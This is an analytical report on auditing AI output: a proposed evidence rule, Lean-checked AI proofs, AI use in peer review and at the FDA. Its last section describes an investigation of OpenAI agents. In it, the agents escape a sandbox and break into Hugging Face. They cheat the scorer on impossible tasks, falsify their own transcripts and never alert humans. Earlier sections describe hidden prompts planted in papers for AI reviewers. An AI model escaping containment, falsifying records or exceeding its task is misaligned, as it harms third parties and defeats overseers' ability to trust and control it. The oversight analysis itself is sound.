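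The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same reliability requirements to AI output offered without an expert. The federal judiciary published a first version for comment in August 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) then revised it so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The party would also have to notify the other side in advance.

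Parts of the draft note to the rule read like an audit plan. Under the note, a judge should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, which records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether the opposing party can get access to it. COMPAS would have done badly on several of these points in 2016. But the rule would not have helped Loomis, because the federal rules of evidence don't govern Wisconsin's courts and mostly don't apply at sentencing even in federal courts, and they don't bind arbitrators either.

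Objectors told the committee that there was no real problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports other worries, including that the rule's first version could cover routine evidence such as location data and that poorer litigants could not afford the experts. The worry about poorer litigants is serious, though without the rule they may face AI evidence that nobody has shown to be reliable.

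In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts before putting the revised rule out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. When the experts met the committee on 15 October, they had trouble distinguishing "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By early November, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

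## Peer review, drug review and machine-written proofs

The draft note to Rule 707 would have judges consider whether anyone can reproduce an AI system's output. Outsiders can go further with some mathematical proofs and recheck every step on their own computers. They have a much harder time checking why a conference accepted a paper, and they can see very little of how a drug regulator uses AI in its reviews.

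### What Lean verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A person or a model states a theorem in Lean and supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions. The check works the same way whoever wrote the proof, so an outsider can check a machine-written proof without access to the model that found it.

The kernel doesn't compare the theorem in the Lean file with the theorem in the paper. This can matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, so 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether any odd number is perfect. Suppose a model claims that none is, and supplies a valid Lean proof of this statement:

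*For every whole number n greater than 1, if the divisors of n add up to n, then n is even.*

The statement has an error that is easy to miss. It counts n among its own divisors, so the divisors of 6 add up to 12, not 6. Every n greater than 1 is divisible by 1 and n, which add up to more than n, so no such n meets the condition. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. The theorem is therefore true, its proof is short, and the kernel correctly accepts it, but we learn nothing about perfect numbers from it. The same condition would also let the model prove that n is odd.

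A mathematician could catch this mistake by testing whether 6 meets the condition, but the model that made it might not. OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026. The model that found the arguments also helped people write the manuscripts and then translated the results into Lean, according to OpenAI's account in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi). If a model misunderstands a problem, it may carry the misunderstanding into the Lean statement, where the kernel won't detect it.

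The Lean proof can also differ from the published one. In September, OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version of its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, mathematicians who relied on the Lean check while studying the paper were reading an argument that Lean had not checked.

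Lean also does not check who had an idea first. The August results came with Lean proofs for all ten problems, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most of the manuscripts came from a fixed procedure that used, on average, as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

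Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results with a Lean proof and 216 without. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that the results without Lean proofs may contain errors.

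On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs.

It is unclear who found the error. OpenAI credits its internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts. Even if OpenAI did find it, its audit came a day too late.

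Nobody seems to have checked the remaining manuscripts systematically. OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says this group confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says it has not endorsed them. The second account better fits the group's job of advising AI companies on how to present and release results. OpenAI ignored some of that advice by not publishing its prompts or the computing time spent on each problem.

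Individual mathematicians have looked at small parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without Lean proofs.

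His worry has a precedent. Early in 2026, mathematicians tested AI systems on ten unpublished research problems in the First Proof challenge. The systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI's newer model is far more capable, so its error rate is probably much lower, but readers of an unformalised manuscript have no good way to estimate it.

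Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. It would also help to know how many written proofs turned out to be wrong when OpenAI tried to translate them into Lean. Readers would trust the unformalised proofs much less if 40 out of 200 had failed than if 2 had.

Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. A Lean proof at least lets mathematicians be confident that a result is true before they spend months trying to understand why, so they don't risk spending that time on a proof that turns out to be wrong.

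### Two claims about the Riemann hypothesis

The manuscript that experts have examined most closely concerns the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the function's zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero), apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claims a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and another claims a bound of 11/12.

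Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how number theorists worked through the argument. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose techniques contributed to the proof, said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that there was still no completed journal review of both manuscripts at the end of October.

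On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. Within about a day, two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

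Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that the proof could be wrong only if several checking programs all had unnoticed bugs. This leaves out the possibility of a wrong statement, which Sutherland also examined. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) lists what he did:

- He compiled all 175,187 files without errors.
- He ran proof checkers that other people had developed independently of Lean. One needed about three minutes, another 28.
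- He confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib, Lean's shared library, defines it.
- He checked that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and did not assume the hypothesis itself.
- He tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis.

This is close to an ideal audit. Anyone can download the evidence and repeat the tests against a standard that Alpöge didn't choose, so his reputation and his employer's interest in the result hardly matter. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean proof made it worth taking seriously.

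Alpöge's proof also shows that OpenAI's weaker claims are true, because if all the zeros have a real part of 1/2, none has a real part above 7/8. OpenAI's argument for those claims could still be faulty, so mathematicians who want to reuse OpenAI's method still have to check it.

All of this requires the company to publish the proof. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Their caution is understandable after the October withdrawals, but nobody else can examine the claim until they finish.

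### Who answers for a proof

A mathematician who signs a paper is expected to answer questions about it and would be embarrassed by a mistake. OpenAI has instead signed its recent results with the company's name, and Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. OpenAI can withdraw a bad proof, but it may have nobody who understands the proof well enough to explain it. In that case, in Bovens's terms, the actor can correct its conduct but can't give an account of it.

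David Holmes, a co-author of the Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that a language model cannot fulfil all the roles of an author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the declaration, which states that credit and responsibility belong to humans. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical preprints, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of it they understand. This seems a better rule than asking only whether someone used AI, because readers also learn whether anyone can answer their questions.

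### How much AI is in peer review

Most scientific papers make claims that no proof checker can settle. Reviewers have to judge whether an experiment was sound and whether its result is new and important. At large machine-learning conferences such as ICLR, several reviewers score each paper, and a more senior researcher called the area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders have estimated how many were written with AI help.

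In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the review text at four conferences, including ICLR 2024. They compared word frequencies in human and AI-written reviews, then worked out which mixture of the two best matched the conference reviews. Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 11 per cent of AI sentences. If it appears in 2 per cent of the conference sentences, about a tenth of them probably came from AI. The method can estimate the overall share fairly well without identifying which reviewers used AI.

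*The AI Review Lottery* (2024), by Latona and colleagues, used a detector on individual ICLR 2024 reviews and classified at least 15.8 per cent as AI-assisted. Among papers near the acceptance threshold, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than comparable papers without one. The study was observational, so some other difference between the papers may explain part of the gap.

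Pangram Labs, which sells the detector it used, classified 21 per cent of reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Even if that figure were twice the true one, AI would have written about one review in ten. The three studies measured different things, so their figures don't form a clear trend.

### Rules and traps

ICLR's 2026 rules let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for what they submitted. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had two policies that year. Some reviewers agreed not to use AI at all, while others could use it for limited purposes, such as understanding a paper or polishing their writing.

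A ban is hard to enforce because a reviewer can deny having used AI, and a detector's score is weak evidence against any one person. Organisers have therefore tried hidden prompts, which featured in a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). ICML put instructions that human readers wouldn't see in the papers it sent to reviewers, telling any AI model to include particular phrases in its review. A reviewer whose review contained those phrases had almost certainly given the file to a model. ICML rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the no-AI rule they had accepted.

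The method produces strong evidence against the people it catches, but it misses anyone who removes the hidden text or rewrites the model's output. Authors have also used hidden text for their own benefit. In 2025, Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 preprints, some telling AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. A reviewer who secretly relies on a model might therefore submit a positive review because the author's hidden text asked for one.

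### Comparing AI reviews with human ones

Conferences have also tested AI openly. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, by Thakkar and colleagues, describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI tool gave some reviewers private feedback on vague, mistaken or unprofessional comments. Of those who received it, 27 per cent revised their reviews. The trial found no significant effect on whether papers were accepted.

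AAAI, a general AI conference, gave every paper under full review for its 2026 meeting an AI-written review. The reviews were clearly labelled and contained no scores, and people made the decisions. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above human ones on qualities including technical accuracy and suggestions for the research.

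This is decent evidence that the AI reviews were useful, because an author can usually tell whether a criticism of her own paper is correct. But she is less likely to notice a flaw that the reviewer missed, and a survey can't show whether AI reviews would lead a conference to accept better papers.

Human decisions are not a reliable benchmark either. In 2021 the conference NeurIPS sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 23 per cent of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. An AI reviewer could match one committee's decisions quite closely and still be no better than the other committee at picking good papers.

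Kirgis and colleagues used better-informed judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS studies and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

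Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and the authors may have favoured their own approach. But they had already worked on the same question, which an ordinary reviewer almost never has. A reviewer with a few hours and a polished manuscript might be impressed by the engineering and miss the faults the authors saw.

### Who audits an acceptance decision

Authors can reply to their reviewers, but the conference's organisers settle most disputes, and a rejected author usually submits the paper somewhere else. Nobody outside the conference has a standing power to reopen the decision. Published reviews help, but they don't show what a reviewer asked an AI model or how much of its answer she checked.

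The organisers may also want AI to help them check the reviews. Related models tend to share errors, so if the author, the reviewer and the organiser all use similar models, the same mistake could get past all three. A model's objections also need checking. When the mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile October results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". Because one OpenAI model had claimed a proof and another had dismissed it, someone still had to read the mathematics.

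A conference could repeat the NeurIPS experiment with one committee using AI and the other working without it. For a sample of papers, it could also pay specialists to rerun the papers' experiments and see which committee had caught the errors. This would be expensive, but the disagreement rate alone wouldn't show which committee was right.

### The FDA's own AI

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The company submits trial results and other evidence, which the agency's reviewers assess. Since June 2025 the reviewers have had an internal AI tool called Elsa.

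In May 2026 the FDA (2026) announced Elsa 4.0, which is available to all staff and can generate documents, analyse data and run custom agents. The agency also merged more than 40 data sources and systems into one platform and began connecting Elsa to it. Reviewers used to upload documents to Elsa themselves, so they knew what it had been given. As Elsa increasingly searches the agency's files, a reviewer may not know which documents it missed.

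Agency officials said AI also helps plan inspections, search the literature and draft documents, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). They said staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for reviews, so AI could save a lot of time.

### What staff have reported

In July 2025, CNN reported that current and former FDA employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent real ones. The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate, like other language models. These complaints concern an early version, and the current one may be much better.

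The FDA now says that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and the use of outputs. Reviewers can catch invented studies relatively easily, because they won't find the source when they look for it, but omissions are much harder to catch. Suppose an application contains twelve reports of liver damage and Elsa's summary mentions nine. A reviewer could compare all nine with the original documents and find no mistakes. She would discover the other three only by searching the application herself, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

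An FDA reviewer may not have time to check an AI tool's output thoroughly. The agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, after large numbers of staff left the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A shortage of reviewers makes a fast tool more attractive and thorough checking less likely.

Agency officials said that AI-assisted redaction, which removes companies' confidential information from documents before the public sees them, is 98 per cent accurate. That may be better than tired lawyers manage, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what the officials counted. If the tool makes 10,000 separate decisions about what to remove, 98 per cent accuracy means 200 mistakes. Publishing a trade secret by mistake is also harder to correct than blacking out too much, because a requester can challenge a redaction but a company can't undo the disclosure.

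Staff also use Elsa to help decide how to handle public records requests. A journalist who asks for records of Elsa's errors could therefore receive documents that Elsa helped select or redact.

### What the FDA expects of companies

The FDA is more demanding about models that companies use to produce evidence. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, sets out seven steps. A company should:

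1. define the question it wants to answer
2. define what the model will do and which other evidence will bear on the question
3. assess the risk, based on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be
4. plan how to show that the model is credible for this use
5. carry out the plan
6. document the results and any departures from the plan
7. decide whether the model is good enough for the purpose.

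One of the guidance's examples is a model that predicts which trial participants are unlikely to have a life-threatening reaction and can therefore go home after taking the drug. If the model alone makes that prediction, its influence is high, and a wrong prediction could be fatal. The company would need strong evidence that the model works for patients like these.

The agency can also assess a tool separately from any particular drug. Shroff (2026) reports in *AI Roundup* that the agency has accepted a letter from the developer of an AI system that predicts whether drugs will injure the liver. Accepting the letter starts the review but is not a finding that the tool works.

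It would be unfair to apply all of these steps to Elsa's office work, such as drafting emails, because the guidance exempts companies' internal workflows and drafting that don't affect patient safety or the reliability of study results. But a summary that determines which reports of liver damage a reviewer reads could affect patient safety. If the reviewer relied heavily on the summary, that use would be high-risk by the agency's two criteria.

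The FDA could test this on applications it has already decided. It could have Elsa summarise a few hundred of them, compare the summaries with the safety problems reviewers originally found, and publish the share of those problems that Elsa missed. Outside specialists with confidential access could check the comparison without exposing companies' secrets. It is uncertain whether the agency will do anything like this, partly because leadership turnover has left its AI strategy in doubt, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

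For now, companies have to look for errors themselves. Skadden advises them to scrutinise the agency's letters for AI-generated reasoning. A company might spot an invented study this way and object to it. But if Elsa's summary omitted a favourable trial result, the letter might contain only true statements, and the company would have trouble telling that a reviewer had never seen the result.

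## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate why its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The researchers depended on records that OpenAI gave them, and on their first two visits those records covered less than a third of what the agents had done. They risked never learning what the records left out, as an FDA reviewer does when working from an incomplete summary.

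### The breach and its discovery

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents escaped and, without human instruction, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

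OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look at its agents. OpenAI connected them to the breach on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and told the public on 21 July.

The outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

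### Seven questions

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and worked on the inquiry under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

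On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally, only test them, or never intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' main actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
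7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last of the seven questions. All seven are questions of fact, and the researchers had no stated standard to compare the answers with. This means OpenAI could not fail, and the work was, strictly speaking, an investigation rather than an audit.

The agreement excluded several questions about OpenAI, including whether its safeguards were effective, how far the security breach went, and whether its own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover that, though it could take weeks or months.

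The inquiry covered only events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report describes earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of cyber test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system. It paused the tests, made repairs and resumed them on 7 July.

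OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not see the significance of the message board, and it concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. This may well be right, but it is the company's account of its own conduct. The May warning fell outside the agreed dates, and although the June decision fell within them, none of the seven questions covered whether it was reasonable. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the researchers' work but told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that it hardly dealt with OpenAI's organisational failures.

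### Checking that the records were complete

The outside researchers worked mainly from a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of longer files, and a set of transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its raw reasoning, the text a model generates while working out what to do. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for anything else they wanted.

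| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of agents' activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, then about 200 more | not yet known |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | a little over 90% |

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30 per cent.

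OpenAI at first preferred to publish with this limitation stated, because collecting everything would take longer, but it then supplied nearly all the missing transcripts. When the researchers repeated their test, they could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set. If 5 per cent of all messages had come from agents outside the set, a random sample of 100 would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of containing at most one such message. Some transcripts still had gaps, so the set covered a smaller share of the agents' activity than of the agents themselves.

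The extra visits made a large difference, because the original plan was for two days on site and the researchers learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but if it had declined, the researchers would have had to publish with 30 per cent of the evidence or not at all.

### The model they could not question

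The researchers had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own staff couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside could run experiments on the model, such as giving it a test it was able to pass and seeing whether it still tried to cheat. The researchers had less than black-box access, although they had far better records of the model's past behaviour than most auditors get.

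They also had too much to read. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If each of the 1,300 transcripts were only a million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than thirty working years to read them all.

Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They report that this sometimes went badly. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the description may have overstated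 the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

The researchers found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. An open-weight model from another developer, running on OpenAI's machines, would have been a useful second reader. It might have made its own mistakes, but it would have had less in common with the agents it was reading about.

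### What they established

They answered most of the seven questions with reasonable confidence:

- The agents collaborated extensively. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances on the test, to gather information for the others.
- The main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which drove them to look for ways to cheat. (OpenAI had not meant to include impossible tasks.)
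- Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it, although their reasoning often acknowledged that it was unethical and outside their task.
- No agent was found to have alerted a human. Between three and six briefly considered it.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The known cases were small experiments, and the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer. They rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people.

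The finding about the agents' motive corrected early accounts of the breach, which described their goal as stealing the answers. If that had been their only goal, better protection of the answers might have been enough to prevent similar breaches.

The researchers couldn't rule out that they had missed skilful falsification, which would be hard to spot in a transcript. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board, but agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it a day before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The researchers also couldn't explain why a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They ran out of time to read much of the analysis they had commissioned on coordination and the evasion of security checks.

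### Who could redact the report

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that wasn't already public. It used this power to remove details of how the research model had been trained and to limit direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. The private version had more than a hundred. OpenAI and the researchers exchanged drafts for more than three weeks.

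One useful protection for the researchers was the report's opening statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. Readers can therefore see where important material is missing and how the researchers judged its importance, but not the material itself.

This works only if the researchers are willing to complain publicly when a company goes too far. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing suggests that they hid a finding. But any investigator who needs an invitation will feel the same pressure, and most will be less candid about it.

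The outside researchers also had no power over OpenAI's response. OpenAI had stopped training and running the research model on 25 July, before they arrived. It then published a plan for stronger containment, monitoring, model training and incident response, which the researchers had agreed not to assess.

### Why California did not require a report

OpenAI chose to make all of this public. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

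*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains how this could happen. The law has four categories of incident, and three of them require actual harm. Loss of control over a model, for instance, counts only if someone is killed or injured. The fourth applies if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

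In July, Arnold and Llerena thought that the breach might meet some of the conditions but probably not all. They couldn't tell from public information whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Snow also spoke more than two weeks before the researchers published their evidence of falsified transcripts. That evidence makes deception easier to argue, because the agents were trying to fool a check that they believed OpenAI would run, although OpenAI had not set it up. Arnold and Llerena considered a materially greater risk of catastrophe the hardest condition to meet, and the state could still say that the incident did not show one.

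The fourth category is somewhat circular, because a developer has to work out whether its agents practised deception before it knows whether there is anything to report. Three specialists with privileged access took six days to establish this about OpenAI's agents, yet a developer has to decide within 15 days. A duty to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would be much easier to apply, because the developer wouldn't need to interpret the agents' reasoning first.

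The Office of Emergency Services replied that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair description of the law, and requiring reports of every minor intrusion would overwhelm the office. But the public would have learned very little even from a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena say a report needs little more than the date and a short summary, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal for submitting such reports confidentially.

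OpenAI now wants a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach. He can issue subpoenas and isn't bound by the seven questions.

### What a parliament could compel

In October 2026 an Australian parliamentary hearing considered a different incident, in which an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists the Hugging Face breach and breaches of Australian government websites by OpenAI's agents among the events that have led to calls for better independent oversight.

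Australian parliamentary committees have powers that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt lacked. They can generally summon witnesses and order them to produce documents. Refusing may be contempt of parliament, punishable under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 by fines and up to six months in prison. The Act also makes it an offence to punish witnesses for their evidence, which could help an employee whose account differs from her employer's.

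A committee also chooses its own questions. It could ask who at OpenAI first learned that an agent had entered the portal, what that person did next and how soon the company told the government. It could also call the officials who ran the portal and ask why the agent was able to get in. The agreement on the Hugging Face inquiry excluded comparable questions about safeguards and OpenAI's response. A company can ask a committee to hear sensitive evidence in private, but the committee decides whether to agree and what to publish.

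These powers are weaker in practice against a foreign company. Most of OpenAI's staff and records are in the United States, where an Australian summons is hard to enforce, so a committee may depend on local employees or on the company's wish to keep doing business in Australia. Members of parliament would also struggle to interpret a thousand transcripts, so they would do better to order the records and appoint specialists to read them.

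American legislators are closer to the records but may not have got further. Mission Local reports that members of Congress have demanded key documents from OpenAI "to little avail". A company risks much less by ignoring a legislator's letter than by ignoring a subpoena.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The researchers and the Australian hearing both came after the breach. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside frontier AI companies to verify any agreed slowdown in AI development. OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

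For the evaluators to be outsiders, another organisation has to employ them. Who pays that organisation and who can end the arrangement matter just as much. An evaluator whose employer depends on Anthropic's money has a reason to be lenient with Anthropic. It is unclear how much of the plan either company has put in place. In late November Goyal and colleagues still treated embedded evaluators as one option to weigh against a larger body of auditors with more independence but less access.

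The main attraction of an embedded evaluator is earlier scrutiny. Wijk and colleagues arrived nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the breach, whereas an embedded evaluator might have seen the alert of 27 June and asked why the test was still running. The evaluator would need access to security alerts as well as model tests, and it is unclear whether access "comparable to the risk teams" includes those alerts.

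Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents may achieve no more than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. The Hugging Face inquiry partly supports this view. The nine OpenAI researchers helped the investigators understand how the company had assembled the data, but the investigators still needed the complete transcripts to discover what the agents had done.

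Chiodo also worries that embedded evaluators would make friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Companies could rotate evaluators every year or so, but each new one would have to learn the systems from scratch, and the reason to embed evaluators is to give them an insider's knowledge of those systems.

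The model may also treat an evaluator differently from a customer. In August the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models adapt their behaviour to who the user appears to be. The models were somewhat more cautious with users identified as employees of AI labs, though the effects were small on average. An evaluator working from a staff account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. She could repeat her tests under several identities, but the effect is harder to detect in newer models because their visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

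### Who decides what gets published

An opinion piece in the Financial Express reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control and that OpenAI has called for editorial independence. These positions sound alike in summary, so the exceptions each company would make matter more than the principle they share.

Under Amodei's terms, as Krywko describes them, Anthropic could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. As written, this power is narrower than OpenAI's in August, when it could redact anything non-public, but it could still cover a great deal. If an evaluator discovered that a particular training method makes agents more likely to falsify their records, Anthropic would have to let her publish that conclusion but could withhold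 the method as proprietary. The public would learn of the problem, but other developers might keep using the method.

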